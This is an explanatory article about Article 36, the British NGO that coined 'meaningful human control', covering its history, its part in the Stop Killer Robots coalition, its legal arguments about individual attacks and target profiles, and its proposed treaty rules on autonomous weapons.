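# Article 36: the UK NGO behind "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons

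## What is Article 36, and what part has it played in the campaign against killer robots?

Article 36 is a British non-governmental organisation (NGO) that works to reduce the harm weapons cause, especially to civilians. It campaigns on several kinds of weapon but is best known for the phrase "meaningful human control", which it put at the centre of the international debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. It also helped to found, and later ran, Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of NGOs that wants a treaty on such weapons.

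An autonomous weapon system, or "killer robot" in the campaigners' language, is a weapon system that, once activated, uses sensors and computing to determine where and when to apply force, without a person choosing the specific target. Richard Moyes, a co-founder of Article 36, explained how these weapons work to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in June 2023 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). A commander activates the weapon in an area, and it applies force if its sensors detect a signal that matches a stored "target profile". Missile defence systems already work this way, scanning part of the sky for a certain radar signature, and Moyes said he did not want to ban them. He was more worried about weapons such as the HAROP, an armed drone that can circle over an area for a long time searching for a match. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)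 defines autonomous weapons in much the same way, and wrote in June 2026 that they were already a reality and were spreading fast.

### The name and the organisation

Moyes and Thomas Nash founded Article 36 in Oslo on 21 January 2011, according to the group's launch announcement. They registered it as a company seven months later. Companies House's *Company Overview for ARTICLE 36 (07755941)* lists a private company limited by guarantee, incorporated on 30 August 2011, with its registered office in Exeter.

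They took the name from a rule of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, whose main texts include the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocol I of 1977. Much of this law applies to individual attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. People who plan or decide on an attack must distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions to spare civilians, and call off the attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage. With autonomous weapons, it is harder to say what counts as one attack, since one activation may lead to several strikes in different places.

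Article 36 of the Protocol applies earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use, a check that lawyers call a weapons review. Each state carries out its own reviews and is not required by the Protocol to publish the results. Britain does not publish its reviews, as the organisation pointed out in a 2013 press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*. The founders thought that individuals and civil society had their own obligation to monitor and challenge what states do with weapons technology, so the name in effect describes the organisation's job of publicly scrutinising a process that governments mostly keep private.

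On its website, Article 36 says its mission is to reduce harm from weapons, promote strong controls on their development and use, and reduce the importance people attach to violence as a means of security. The last aim goes well beyond arms law. The group wants a world with "the minimum reliance on weapons" rather than their complete elimination.

Article 36 is small, with seven staff and two consultants on a recent staff list. Most of them work on explosive weapons, and only Moyes's entry lists autonomous weapons as a current area of work. He and Laura Boillot are the directors, and Nash is no longer on the list. "Director" is a job title here, and a separate board oversees the company. The Companies House register of officers shows that Moyes sat on the board for only five months, until 31 January 2012. Nash left the board at about the same time, and outside directors joined. The present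 board includes a fund manager, a former director of the NGO Landmine Action, and Paddy Walker, a former army officer with a doctorate on autonomous weapons.

### A method from the cluster munition campaign

Moyes began by setting up and managing bomb-disposal projects in the field for the Mines Advisory Group, a British charity. He then became director of policy at Landmine Action and co-chair of the Cluster Munition Coalition, the NGO alliance behind the 2008 treaty that bans cluster bombs. Nash coordinated the coalition for seven years and stepped down on 31 January 2011 (Cluster Munition Coalition, 2011), ten days after Article 36 was founded in Oslo. Boillot also directed the coalition for a time. Nash told UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, that he and Moyes set up a new organisation because they could see no existing one in which they would be free to take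 up any weapons issue that needed attention.

They kept working the way they had learned to. Article 36 tries to name a problem so that diplomats can treat it as a separate subject, unites NGOs around that name, and looks for governments willing to write rules.

"Explosive weapons in populated areas" is the clearest case. *A New Agenda on Explosive Force* (Moyes and Nash, 2011) described the use of explosive force where civilians are concentrated as an everyday occurrence, with the fighting in Libya and Côte d'Ivoire as prominent examples. The phrase groups together mortar shells, aircraft bombs and car bombs, which differ in almost every technical and legal respect but do similar things to people in a crowded street. By 2011 Moyes and Nash were coordinating the International Network on Explosive Weapons, a group of NGOs. In 2022 states adopted a political declaration on the subject, which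 does not bind them as a treaty would. In *What We Do*, Article 36 takes credit for framing the issue and, with its partners, for driving the civil society side of the process.

On nuclear weapons, Article 36's new idea was that states without them could negotiate a ban even if the nuclear powers stayed away. From 2013 it convened discussions at which sympathetic governments worked out a strategy, and it took part in the negotiations that produced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. Article 36 says this reframing "unlocked" the process. That may overstate its role, since many others worked for the treaty, especially the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize that year. Nash served on the campaign's board, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Thomas Nash* notes. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty,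 which critics take as proof that a treaty without the powers that matter changes little. Article 36 replies that legal and social norms shape what people consider acceptable, and so can reduce harm from weapons over time.

The same disagreement has arisen in the diplomacy on autonomous weapons. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty, and since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts under the same treaty. CCW members decide by consensus, so one determined objector can block a decision. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that a few military powers had held up a ban at the convention's Review Conference in December 2021, although dozens of countries wanted one. After one round of talks ended without agreement, Verity Coyle of Amnesty International said in an Amnesty International UK statement that committed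 states should start a process outside the convention, and cited landmines and cluster munitions as precedents. The coalition has since become more flexible about the forum. In an August 2026 briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) told states that the exact route mattered less than starting.

### Funders and official ties

Article 36 publishes the names of its funders. They include the governments of Norway, Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, the Holy See, the European Commission's humanitarian aid department, a programme of the Canadian defence ministry and the British government's Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre. The Open Society Foundations and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust are among the foundations listed. Two funders come from the field of artificial intelligence, DeepMind, which is Google's AI laboratory, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned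 with the dangers of powerful technologies. The institute gave its support in partnership with Arizona State University. The list gives no sums or dates, so it doesn't show how far Article 36 depends on any of these funders.

In its *Annual Report 2021* (2021), Action on Armed Violence thanks the Norwegian foreign ministry for major funding that came through an agreement with Article 36. Action on Armed Violence was formerly called Landmine Action, which used to employ Moyes.

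The organisation states that its work is independent of its funders and partners, and that neither side necessarily agrees with the other's positions. But Norway, Austria, Ireland and Switzerland were among 42 states that declared in September 2025 that they were ready to move towards negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*. These governments share the group's aim, which is very likely part of why they support it. That does not mean they dictate its positions. The British government is on the same list, and Article 36 has publicly criticised British policy on autonomous weapons since 2013. DeepMind's presence among the funders and partners is not evidence that the company wants a treaty.

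Moyes also serves on the UK Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which gives him access to officials whose policy he wants to change. His membership does not mean that the ministry follows his advice or that he approves of what it does.

### From the first call to the London launch

In March 2012 Article 36 called for a ban on military systems that can select and attack targets autonomously. Its later *Killer robots debate gets serious* describes it as the first NGO to call for an international ban, while crediting the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and scholars, with pushing for a prohibition since 2009. Whether Article 36 was first depends on what counts as an NGO. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), lists the committee among the coalition's "international NGOs".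 Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, had also called for a ban in an article of April 2011. Still, the campaigners had been mostly roboticists and ethicists until 2012, when people who had already helped to bring about a weapons treaty took up the cause.

Human Rights Watch, a large NGO based in New York, initiated the coalition. In *Passing the Baton*, Mary Wareham of its arms division writes that it invited a dozen activists from a handful of organisations to discuss the matter in October 2012. Representatives of seven NGOs established the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at that meeting, in New York on 19 October. Many of them knew one another from the campaigns on landmines and cluster munitions. A month later, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, the first detailed case against autonomous weapons from a civil society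 organisation.

Article 36 hosted the campaign's public launch in London. On 22 April 2013, 60 people from 33 NGOs met to plan their strategy, and the next day the campaigners held a news conference at the Frontline Club and took a talking robot to Parliament Square. Article 36 was one of nine NGOs on the steering committee, and Wareham was the first coordinator, but some of the press thought the campaign belonged to Article 36. IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* reported that "pressure group Article 36" had launched "its" campaign.

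The new campaign called for a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. Article 36 supported this ban, but its paper *Killer Robots*, published the same month, placed it within a wider argument that international law should require states to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control.

Wareham recalls that media pundits mocked the campaign's name and called its goal futile. She answers that government officials, including serving military officers, had been expecting such a campaign, and some had even hoped for one. The attention the issue received in the campaign's first months supports her account. Human Rights Watch (2013) counted more than two dozen countries that spoke on the issue for the first time at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013, and by October several governments were asking for international talks.

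### Running the coalition, 2021 to 2024

Wareham coordinated the campaign for more than eight years. Article 36 took over in March 2021, with Moyes as campaign coordinator, under what the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022) calls a new "hosting and coordination arrangement". The coalition wanted its staff to speak for it more often, under Article 36's guidance, to give it "one voice, many faces". Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2021* (2024) describes an eight-person team that Article 36 "coordinated and supported". Mines Action Canada, another founding member, was the legal and financial sponsor, so Article 36 did not control the money. The steering committee as a whole remained responsible for governance.

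The coalition's membership grew from 174 organisations in March 2021 to 274 four years later. By 2022 the coalition was asking for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, which is much closer to Article 36's thinking than the blanket ban of 2013. This shift began before the new coordinator took over. In November 2020, while Wareham was still in charge, the coalition adopted a statement of its vision and values whose goals already combined a prohibition with a requirement of meaningful human control. The ICRC, which is not a member, called for a similar mix of bans and restrictions in May 2021.

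Moyes coordinated the coalition until 2024. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes how the coalition was then becoming an independent association in Geneva. Nicole van Rooijen, who came from the ICRC, became its executive director in January 2025. Article 36 now holds one of nine seats on the steering committee, which oversees membership, grants and staffing and advises on policy and strategy. By the end of 2025 the coalition had 301 member organisations in 76 countries. Elizabeth Minor, an adviser at Article 36 for years, became the coalition's head of policy in August 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Our team*.

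Article 36 has meanwhile kept building alliances under its own name. On 15 October 2026 its representative Caitlin Travers read a statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee on behalf of 85 civil society organisations and coalitions, which the group published as *Joint Civil Society Statement on Armed Drones* (2026). The signatories asked states to start work on new international standards for armed drones and to move urgently to negotiations on autonomous weapons.

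## What does Article 36 mean by "meaningful human control"?

Article 36 wants a person to understand and decide on every attack, even when sensors and software choose exactly what a weapon hits. Its full phrase is "meaningful human control over individual attacks", where "meaningful" means substantial and not just nominal. The group has mostly explained the phrase by listing what the control requires, first in April 2013 and then more fully in 2016.

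In the April 2013 paper, Article 36 cited a British minister's promise that weapons would always be under human control and asked what that would involve. It named three requirements and said there might be more. First, the operator and others responsible for planning the attack need adequate information on the target area, the mission's aims, the reasons for proposing any specific object as a target, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. Second, the operator must start the attack with a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

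All of this applies to each attack separately. Even with a fully autonomous weapon, someone would set the limits of its mission beforehand, but Article 36 did not think that was enough. It accepted that a single attack could include several target objects. But each further attack the weapon makes has a different target, surroundings and likely effects, which nobody has considered.

### Who coined the phrase?

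Article 36 wrote in 2016 that it had coined the phrase, and outside experts agree. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, credits Article 36 with the phrase. Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) traces its first use to Article 36's April 2013 paper.

Article 36 deserves credit for the phrase "meaningful human control" and for making the idea central to the debate, but the idea itself is older. UNIDIR noted that experts whom the International Committee for Robot Arms Control brought together in Berlin in 2010 had already warned of "the loss of human control" over lethal force. In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued a directive requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

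Article 36 itself added the word "meaningful" and the last three words, "over individual attacks". Many people who took up the phrase left out those last three words. For example, *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, described fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. So people who use the same phrase may mean control over a weapon, over its targeting functions or over an attack.

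### The premises and elements of 2016

Heather Roff, a political scientist who works on autonomous weapons, began to develop the concept with Moyes in 2014. For a CCW meeting in April 2016, they wrote a briefing, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes 2016), and Article 36 issued a separate background paper that drew on their work. Both papers start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who simply presses "fire" when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) had used a similar example, of someone who presses a button every time a light comes on. The premises establish that humans must have substantial control, but not how much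 is enough.

The Article 36 paper then lists four elements that together make up control:

- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The weapon should respond in expected ways, seldom fail, do no serious harm when it does fail, and make sense to the people who actually use it.
- Accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the place where it will operate.
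- Timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention. A person has to activate the weapon while the information is still valid, and may need a way to stop it later.
- Accountability to a certain standard. This covers the commander, but also the people who make and maintain the technology and those who supply the information.

In 2016 Article 36 kept all three of its 2013 requirements and added the first element and the possibility of intervening after the attack has begun. It also extended accountability to designers and intelligence staff. In its 2013 paper, Article 36 had asked for information on why "any specific object" was a proposed target. Taken literally, that would rule out every weapon that finds its own target after launch. In 2016 it asked instead that users know what types of object the weapon will treat as targets, which suits autonomous weapons much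 better.

Speaking for Article 36 at the Group of Governmental Experts, Moyes later adopted other delegations' distinction between control by design and control in use (Article 36, 2019). Control by design concerns how a system works in the abstract, including its target profile, whether a commander can understand that profile, and whether the profile stays fixed once the system is running. Control in use depends on the situation, above all on limits to the area and duration of the weapon's operation. Even a well-designed weapon can therefore lack meaningful human control if someone uses it over too large an area.

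Meaningful human control does not require a person to fire every shot. After a 2024 conference in Vienna, Roff wrote in *Magnifying human confusion*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that the concept had always been about processes and rules, never physical control. No one has physical control over an arrow in flight, for example. She thought the concept meant essentially the same as the American "appropriate human judgment". But under the 2016 briefing, good procedures are not enough by themselves. Roff and Moyes wrote there that a weapon may not move from one attack to another unless a human orders it to.

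### Is the phrase too vague?

Critics have long complained about the word "meaningful". Horowitz and Scharre warned that, without a clear definition, the phrase could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that seems to settle the issue without doing so. Ten years later, in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), the legal scholar Masoud Zamani concluded that the phrase had yet to provide a clear and enforceable standard. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (2026), Holland Michel blames the word for much of the deadlock among states. He writes that for some people control means keeping a hand on the trigger, while for others an engineer exercises some control by coding part of the targeting software.

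Article 36 replies that the critics are fixating on the adjective, and that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would also leave open what human control has to consist of. It prefers "meaningful" because the word is broad and suggests human meaning instead of something bureaucratic. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) calls the term a placeholder. In *An urgent priority for humanity* (2015), Thomas Nash told states that he was a bit surprised to hear the concept called vague, since some of the statements that called it vague also included assurances about human control. UNIDIR added that the law of war already contains undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering".

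This reply is a good defence of the word "meaningful". Holland Michel's alternative, "mindful" human control, asks for a user who is present, conscious and undistracted, but a fully attentive user could still send a weapon to search a whole province. The reply is a weaker defence of the concept, because a placeholder is only useful if somebody eventually defines it. Article 36's four elements identify what to examine, and each requires enough of something, but the 2016 papers set no threshold. Roff and Moyes said that setting one would be a political choice, so two governments can accept all four elements and still disagree about the same weapon.

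Article 36 left the term open partly on purpose. According to Roff in her Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article, Moyes privately called meaningful human control a "political concept", designed to get states to discuss a binding prohibition. A numerical definition would have given them something to reject immediately.

### The argument from "attacks"

The words "individual attacks" tie the phrase to international humanitarian law. In its 2016 background paper, Article 36 cited articles 51, 52 and 57 of Additional Protocol I to argue that the law already assumes a certain kind of human control.

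Article 36 began by asking whom the law binds. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places duties on people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Article 36 therefore considers it a confusion to ask, as diplomats often do, whether an autonomous weapon could "follow the law". A weapon that responds to the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle is carrying out a process, and the commander must judge whether using that process would be lawful.

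The law also requires people to judge particular targets at particular times. Under article 51, an attack is indiscriminate unless the attackers direct it at a specific military objective. Under article 52, an object counts as a military objective only if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge may stop qualifying once the enemy has left. Articles 51 and 57 also require people to weigh civilian harm against military advantage and to call off an unlawful attack.

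Article 36 argues that people must make a legal judgement about each attack. One attack may involve several strikes, but it needs limits in space and time. Otherwise a general could approve an entire campaign because of its expected overall result, and that single approval would cover many smaller actions that were unlawful in themselves. Article 36 concludes that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement and some means of acting on it. The machine also may not set its own military objectives.

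Article 36 thinks programmers cannot make these judgements in advance, because the law requires people to decide case by case. Its 2013 paper also argued that a person has to make a moral judgement, because no one can specify the exact point at which civilian harm becomes excessive. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes one group of experts who see technology as the only limit, so that a more sophisticated weapon needs less control from its user during an attack. Others believe that the law demands human judgement however good the weapon becomes. Article 36 takes the second view, so better target recognition would not refute its argument.

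The argument is weaker on where one attack ends. The 2016 paper sets no maximum area, duration or number of targets, and lawyers disagree even about when an attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues think it begins when the user activates the weapon, since anything in the area that fits the target profile is then in danger. On another interpretation, an attack begins whenever the system detects or selects a target. If a drone finds ten targets, there would be ten attacks under the second interpretation, which would seem to require ten human judgements. Under the first, all ten strikes might belong to one attack that a commander judged once, hours earlier.

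Article 36 fears that autonomy will lead armed forces to interpret "an attack" more and more broadly. As weapons search larger areas for longer, it becomes convenient to call the whole search one attack. Commanders would then assess the risk to civilians less precisely, and the same legal duties would require less and less of them. Roff and Moyes tried to prevent this by placing control at the tactical level, the lowest of the three levels at which armed forces plan. Orders from an operational or strategic commander would not count as control over an attack. This excludes the most extreme cases but leaves open how large a tactical attack can be.

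### Is existing law enough?

The British Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt told Parliament in March 2013 that existing humanitarian law was sufficient to regulate autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre asked what problem would be left for meaningful human control to solve if an autonomous weapon could meet every requirement of the laws of war, including distinction and proportionality. They reported three possible answers from its supporters: nobody might be accountable for a malfunction, people might lose moral responsibility for killing, and a weapon that is lawful when it works might do enormous damage when it fails.

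Article 36 replied to Burt that if Britain thought the law already ruled out fully autonomous weapons, it should support a treaty that made this explicit, and if it thought the law allowed them, there was all the more reason for a new rule. In 2016 Article 36 added an example to show how much the law leaves open. If a weapon will strike each vehicle in a group of fighting vehicles, it may be reasonable to treat this as one attack when the group is in a limited area that the commander knows about. As the vehicles spread out, the commander knows less about the surroundings of each, until a legal judgement is no longer reasonable, at a point the law does not define.

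Article 36 argues both that the law already requires human judgement and that states need a new law. These claims are consistent because Article 36 (2014) described human control as implicit in existing law and at risk of erosion, and a written rule could protect what people had taken for granted. The vehicle example shows that existing law leaves an important question unanswered, but a treaty that only required "meaningful human control over individual attacks" would not answer it either. States would also have to agree on limits, or at least on how to set them.

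### A shell and a drone

In 2013 Article 36 mentioned the SMArt 155, a "sensor-fuzed" artillery shell, which uses sensors to find a vehicle in the area where it comes down. To use invented numbers, a shell of this type might search 0.04 square kilometres (200 by 200 metres) for 20 seconds, while a drone with the same sensors, looking for the same armoured vehicles, might search 100 square kilometres for six hours.

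The two weapons might be equally predictable and reliable on a test range, because they respond to the same signals in the same way. But the drone is less predictable and reliable in use, because it will encounter much more of its surroundings, and Article 36 holds that predictability depends mostly on how a technology interacts with its environment.

The commander's information differs even more. Before firing the shell, the commander can ask an observer whether there are armoured vehicles in that field and whether any civilians are nearby. No observer can report on every road and village in 100 square kilometres, and whatever the commander knows will be six hours old by the end of the flight. Suppose every 100 square kilometres receives an average of one vehicle per hour that the commander doesn't know about and the sensors would accept as a target. The drone's area would then receive six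 on average during the search, while the chance of one arriving in the shell's square would be about 1 in 450,000. The difference is this large because the drone's area is 2,500 times as large and its search lasts 1,080 times as long, and the two factors multiply.

No one can recall the shell, but little is likely to change during its 20 seconds of flight. In six hours the enemy might surrender or a column of refugees might arrive, so the drone's commander would need a way to stop it. Article 36 asks for a "potential" for intervention and ties the need for it to the operation's length. This is more realistic than the International Committee for Robot Arms Control's 2014 proposal, which required a means of quickly suspending any attack. Horowitz and Scharre pointed out that this would arguably outlaw weapons as old as the sling. But the drone's commander would depend on a radio link, and if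 the enemy jammed it, the only remaining control would be a strict limit on flight time.

Accountability is also easier to establish with the shell. If it hits a civilian vehicle, investigators can ask what the commander knew when firing it. The drone's commander could plausibly answer that nobody could have foreseen that the vehicle would be in that village five hours later.

The shell could pass Article 36's tests, but the drone, used in this way, very probably fails them. The same drone might pass if the commander restricted it to one square kilometre for ten minutes and had someone watching the ground. Article 36 notes that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area of land, so a single limit in square kilometres would not suit every case.

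### Are national weapons reviews enough?

Some states argue that the weapons reviews they already have to carry out will stop any autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the law. Article 36 thinks these reviews are important but not enough on their own. In its 2016 background paper, it objected that autonomy may weaken the tests that reviewers apply. One reviewer might accept a drone's six-hour search as a single attack and approve the weapon, while a stricter reviewer might reject it.

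In 2017, Article 36 offered a compromise in which states would first adopt a legal duty to ensure human control, and reviewers would then check new weapons against it. They would ask, for example, whether a commander can limit the area and time of operation enough to evaluate each use of force, what the system reports back, and whether the commander can switch it off. They would also review an approved weapon again if its software changed, or if someone connected an armed drone to a separate computer that gave it targeting instructions.

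Roff is less sure that the unit of attack matters at this stage, and wrote in her Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article that, if a weapon can be used lawfully, the level at which reviewers analyse it does not necessarily matter. The drone example suggests that it does, because the same machine can be acceptable over one field and unacceptable over a whole district. Reviewers could approve it on condition that commanders keep within certain limits, but each country would choose its own limits, often in secret. Article 36 is right that reviews alone won't produce a common standard. Its proposal would make reviews more consistent by giving reviewers the same questions, but the 2017 paper, like those of 2016, draws no clear line between sufficient and insufficient control. Until states agree on that line, two reviewers could give the same answers and still reach opposite verdicts.

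## What rules does Article 36 want in a treaty on autonomous weapons?

Article 36 wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can properly control, and sets conditions on the use of all others. It arrived at these rules by examining how the weapons find their targets, which gave it something more concrete to regulate than "meaningful human control".

### Target profiles

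Moyes set out the basic idea in Article 36's *Target profiles* in August 2019. He divided weapons by what the commander specifies. With an ordinary gun, artillery shell or bomb, a person decides where and when force should land. With an autonomous weapon, a person specifies only a kind of thing, in the form of a target profile. Some guided missiles fit neither description. If a person picks out a particular ship on radar and the missile follows it, the person has chosen the target but not the exact place of impact.

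For an anti-personnel landmine, the profile may be a weight of more than 10 kilograms on a pressure plate. The designers had enemy soldiers in mind, but children, cows and cars also weigh more than that. An anti-vehicle mine may need 150 kilograms, but a 2001 Loughborough University study for Landmine Action found that a skipping child could press down even harder.

Moyes concluded that a profile only approximates what people intend, so a commander has to know what else fits it. For example, a weapon might look for hot vehicle engines in an area where three armoured vehicles and nine civilian lorries are driving. If it strikes once and is equally likely to find any of the twelve first, it has a one in four chance of hitting a military vehicle. Those are the odds when the weapon works properly, and a sharper sensor would not improve them unless someone also narrowed the profile. But a very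 narrow profile may miss real targets that differ slightly from the stored pattern.

### A process, not an object

Article 36 (2024) told the UN Secretary-General in May 2024 that states should think of autonomous weapons as processes, rather than as objects like landmines, which people can recognise when they dig them up. For example, an operator can fly an armed drone and choose what it fires at. If the same drone takes its instructions from a separate computer and sensor system, a person no longer chooses the target, and the drone becomes part of an autonomous weapon system.

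A treaty therefore cannot just list forbidden machines. Many of its rules have to cover what users know and do, which makes breaches harder to prove. For example, someone who recovers a wrecked drone may not be able to tell whether an operator chose its last target. Article 36's submission does not propose inspections or any other way to verify compliance.

Article 36 does not define the problem by the use of artificial intelligence either. A pressure mine contains no AI, and "AI" covers so many computing and statistical methods that a definition based on it would be hard to apply. Some governments wanted to discuss only very advanced systems. Germany proposed a definition limited to weapons that work without pre-defined goals, and France said in 2018 that no fully autonomous lethal weapons existed. Moyes thought Germany's definition was too narrow as a starting point, but that the weapons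 it described should arguably be illegal.

Article 36 thinks AI makes control harder. When engineers train software to recognise tanks, it may be impossible to tell which features the software relies on, and it may react to something that looks nothing like a tank to a human. The commander then has no good way to predict its mistakes. If the software can also change its target profile after launch, the weapon may use a profile the commander never assessed. Biased training data is a further problem, especially when the targets are people.

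Article 36 (2019) suggested banning weapons whose target profiles come from machine learning if commanders do not know what actually triggers the weapon. The 2024 submission is more flexible, as whether a machine-learned profile of an enemy tank is acceptable would depend on how the software works and what its users can understand about it. This flexibility should help a treaty stay relevant as technology changes, but a state could sign it without knowing whether its own image-recognition software was legal.

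### The rules proposed in 2024

Article 36 thinks the treaty could be short. Its submission proposes:

- A ban on using autonomous weapons to target people directly.
- Duties on users to understand the weapon, including what will trigger it, to evaluate the place where they would use it, and to limit the area and duration of its operation so that they can apply existing law in a meaningful way.
- A ban on weapons that nobody could use in accordance with those duties.

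Diplomats call this a two-tier approach, because it prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The duties also determine part of what the treaty would prohibit. A weapon would be illegal everywhere if its software were so opaque that no user could understand what triggers it. A commander who sent an understandable drone to search a whole province for a day would break the rules, but the drone itself would remain legal.

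States would need to agree on what users must understand and manage, which is easier to negotiate than definitions of "autonomy" or "human control". Article 36's *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems* (2019) pointed out that states would not need to agree on those definitions first. But the submission qualifies each of the users' duties with the word "sufficiently" and, like the 2016 papers, sets no threshold. In 2019, Moyes considered numerical limits on the number and scale of strikes but thought they would perhaps be arbitrary because the weapons vary so much.

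Existing law does not settle how strictly to read the duties Article 36 proposes. In 2023, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, described a dispute over whether the "specific military objective" that an attack requires can be a whole class of targets. A state that accepts a whole class would read the duties much more loosely than one that wants the commander to know which vehicles are there.

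### Missile defence and nominal approval

Article 36 counts Israel's Iron Dome rocket-defence system and the American naval system Aegis as autonomous weapon systems. Some states have worried that a treaty would outlaw them. This is one reason some governments prefer the term "lethal" autonomous weapons, which they hope will exclude defensive systems.

Article 36 would regulate missile defence systems such as Iron Dome, but not prohibit them. Their crews can understand what triggers them and control where and for how long they operate, and the targets are weapons, not people. Article 36's earlier paper *Ban autonomous armed robots* called for a red line at fully autonomous targeting and mentioned missile defence as a case that might need more thought. The group now proposes two tiers of rules, prohibition and regulation, so the treaty could cover these systems without banning them.

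The argument fits Iron Dome better than Aegis, which can also fire at aircraft carrying people. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser equipped with Aegis mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Abbas (2020), who considers a blanket ban on autonomous weapons premature, uses the case to illustrate problems of accountability. The attack was not autonomous, because people decided to fire, but it is a reason to apply the duty to evaluate the surroundings to defensive systems too.

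Armed forces could also try to evade a treaty by having a person approve whatever the computer proposes. In July 2024 the chair of the expert group in Geneva circulated a draft under which weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation would still count as autonomous. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) supported this as a way to close loopholes. For example, an operator might have two seconds to confirm each target and see only a coloured box on a screen. Under the rules Article 36 wants, the operator's approval would not take the weapon outside the treaty, and if the boxes represented people, the treaty would ban the weapon. An operator with twenty seconds and a clear video picture is harder to classify, and neither the draft nor Article 36's comments give a test for when approval stops being nominal.

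### Should states ban weapons that target people?

Article 36 calls this ban a "critical moral and societal priority". In Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), Maya Brehm distinguishes the fear that a weapon will target the wrong people from the objection that nobody should be targeted this way.

The law allows attacks on enemy soldiers unless they are wounded and defenceless or have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A sensor may detect a rifle, but Brehm writes that holding a rifle would not be enough to make someone a lawful target, even together with clothing, gestures and location; someone has to interpret what that person is doing.

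Bias could add to the errors. Moyes mentions a 2012 *New York Times* report that the United States counted military-age men killed in drone strike zones as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. An aide to the president called that description a "wild oversimplification". If officials can assume that the dead were combatants, Moyes asks, why would they not build that assumption into a weapon? Article 36 does not think checking the training data would be an adequate substitute for a ban.

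The moral objection to weapons that target people is that they reduce a person to a few data points and then kill whoever matches them. Human Rights Watch argues that fully autonomous weapons could not respect human dignity even if they adequately protected human life. But Article 36 would allow a weapon that targets tanks, even though it could kill the soldiers inside. Moyes says he objects to using people as target profiles, not to every death a weapon causes. Brehm accepts that many of her objections also apply to weapons aimed at objects, though she thinks such weapons may be justifiable in limited circumstances.

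Opponents of a ban compare autonomous weapons with human soldiers, who panic, hate and take revenge. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre describes the roboticist Ron Arkin's argument that these weapons could be programmed never to break the laws of war. A machine also has no life to protect, so it could hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. If such weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, banning them would lead to more civilian deaths.

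Dawes (2022) replied on Article 36's behalf in *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*. He argues that atrocities come mostly from systems that teach ordinary people to regard others as inferior, and that software can absorb the same prejudices. He also argues that autonomous weapons would give more power to whoever controls them, including commanders who don't care about the law. Distance makes killing easier, he adds, and the victims of an autonomous weapon are more distant than any others because they are still hypothetical when someone launches it.

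Dawes argues convincingly that Arkin's machine would obey the law only if its programmers wanted it to. He also points out that most harm to civilians comes from collateral damage, mistakes and a gradual acceptance of both, so removing rage from the battlefield would not prevent most of it. But this point could also support Arkin's case, because better sensors might reduce mistakes. Dawes doesn't compare soldiers and autonomous weapons in similar conditions. His argument about distance also applies to bombers and artillery, and one of his own examples is the bombing of Hiroshima, which a human crew carried out.

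The proposal has come up again since the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, which did not agree on a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, an outcome the ICRC (2026) regretted. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's law and policy blog on 3 December, calls for revisiting the idea of a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

### Which arguments depend on performance?

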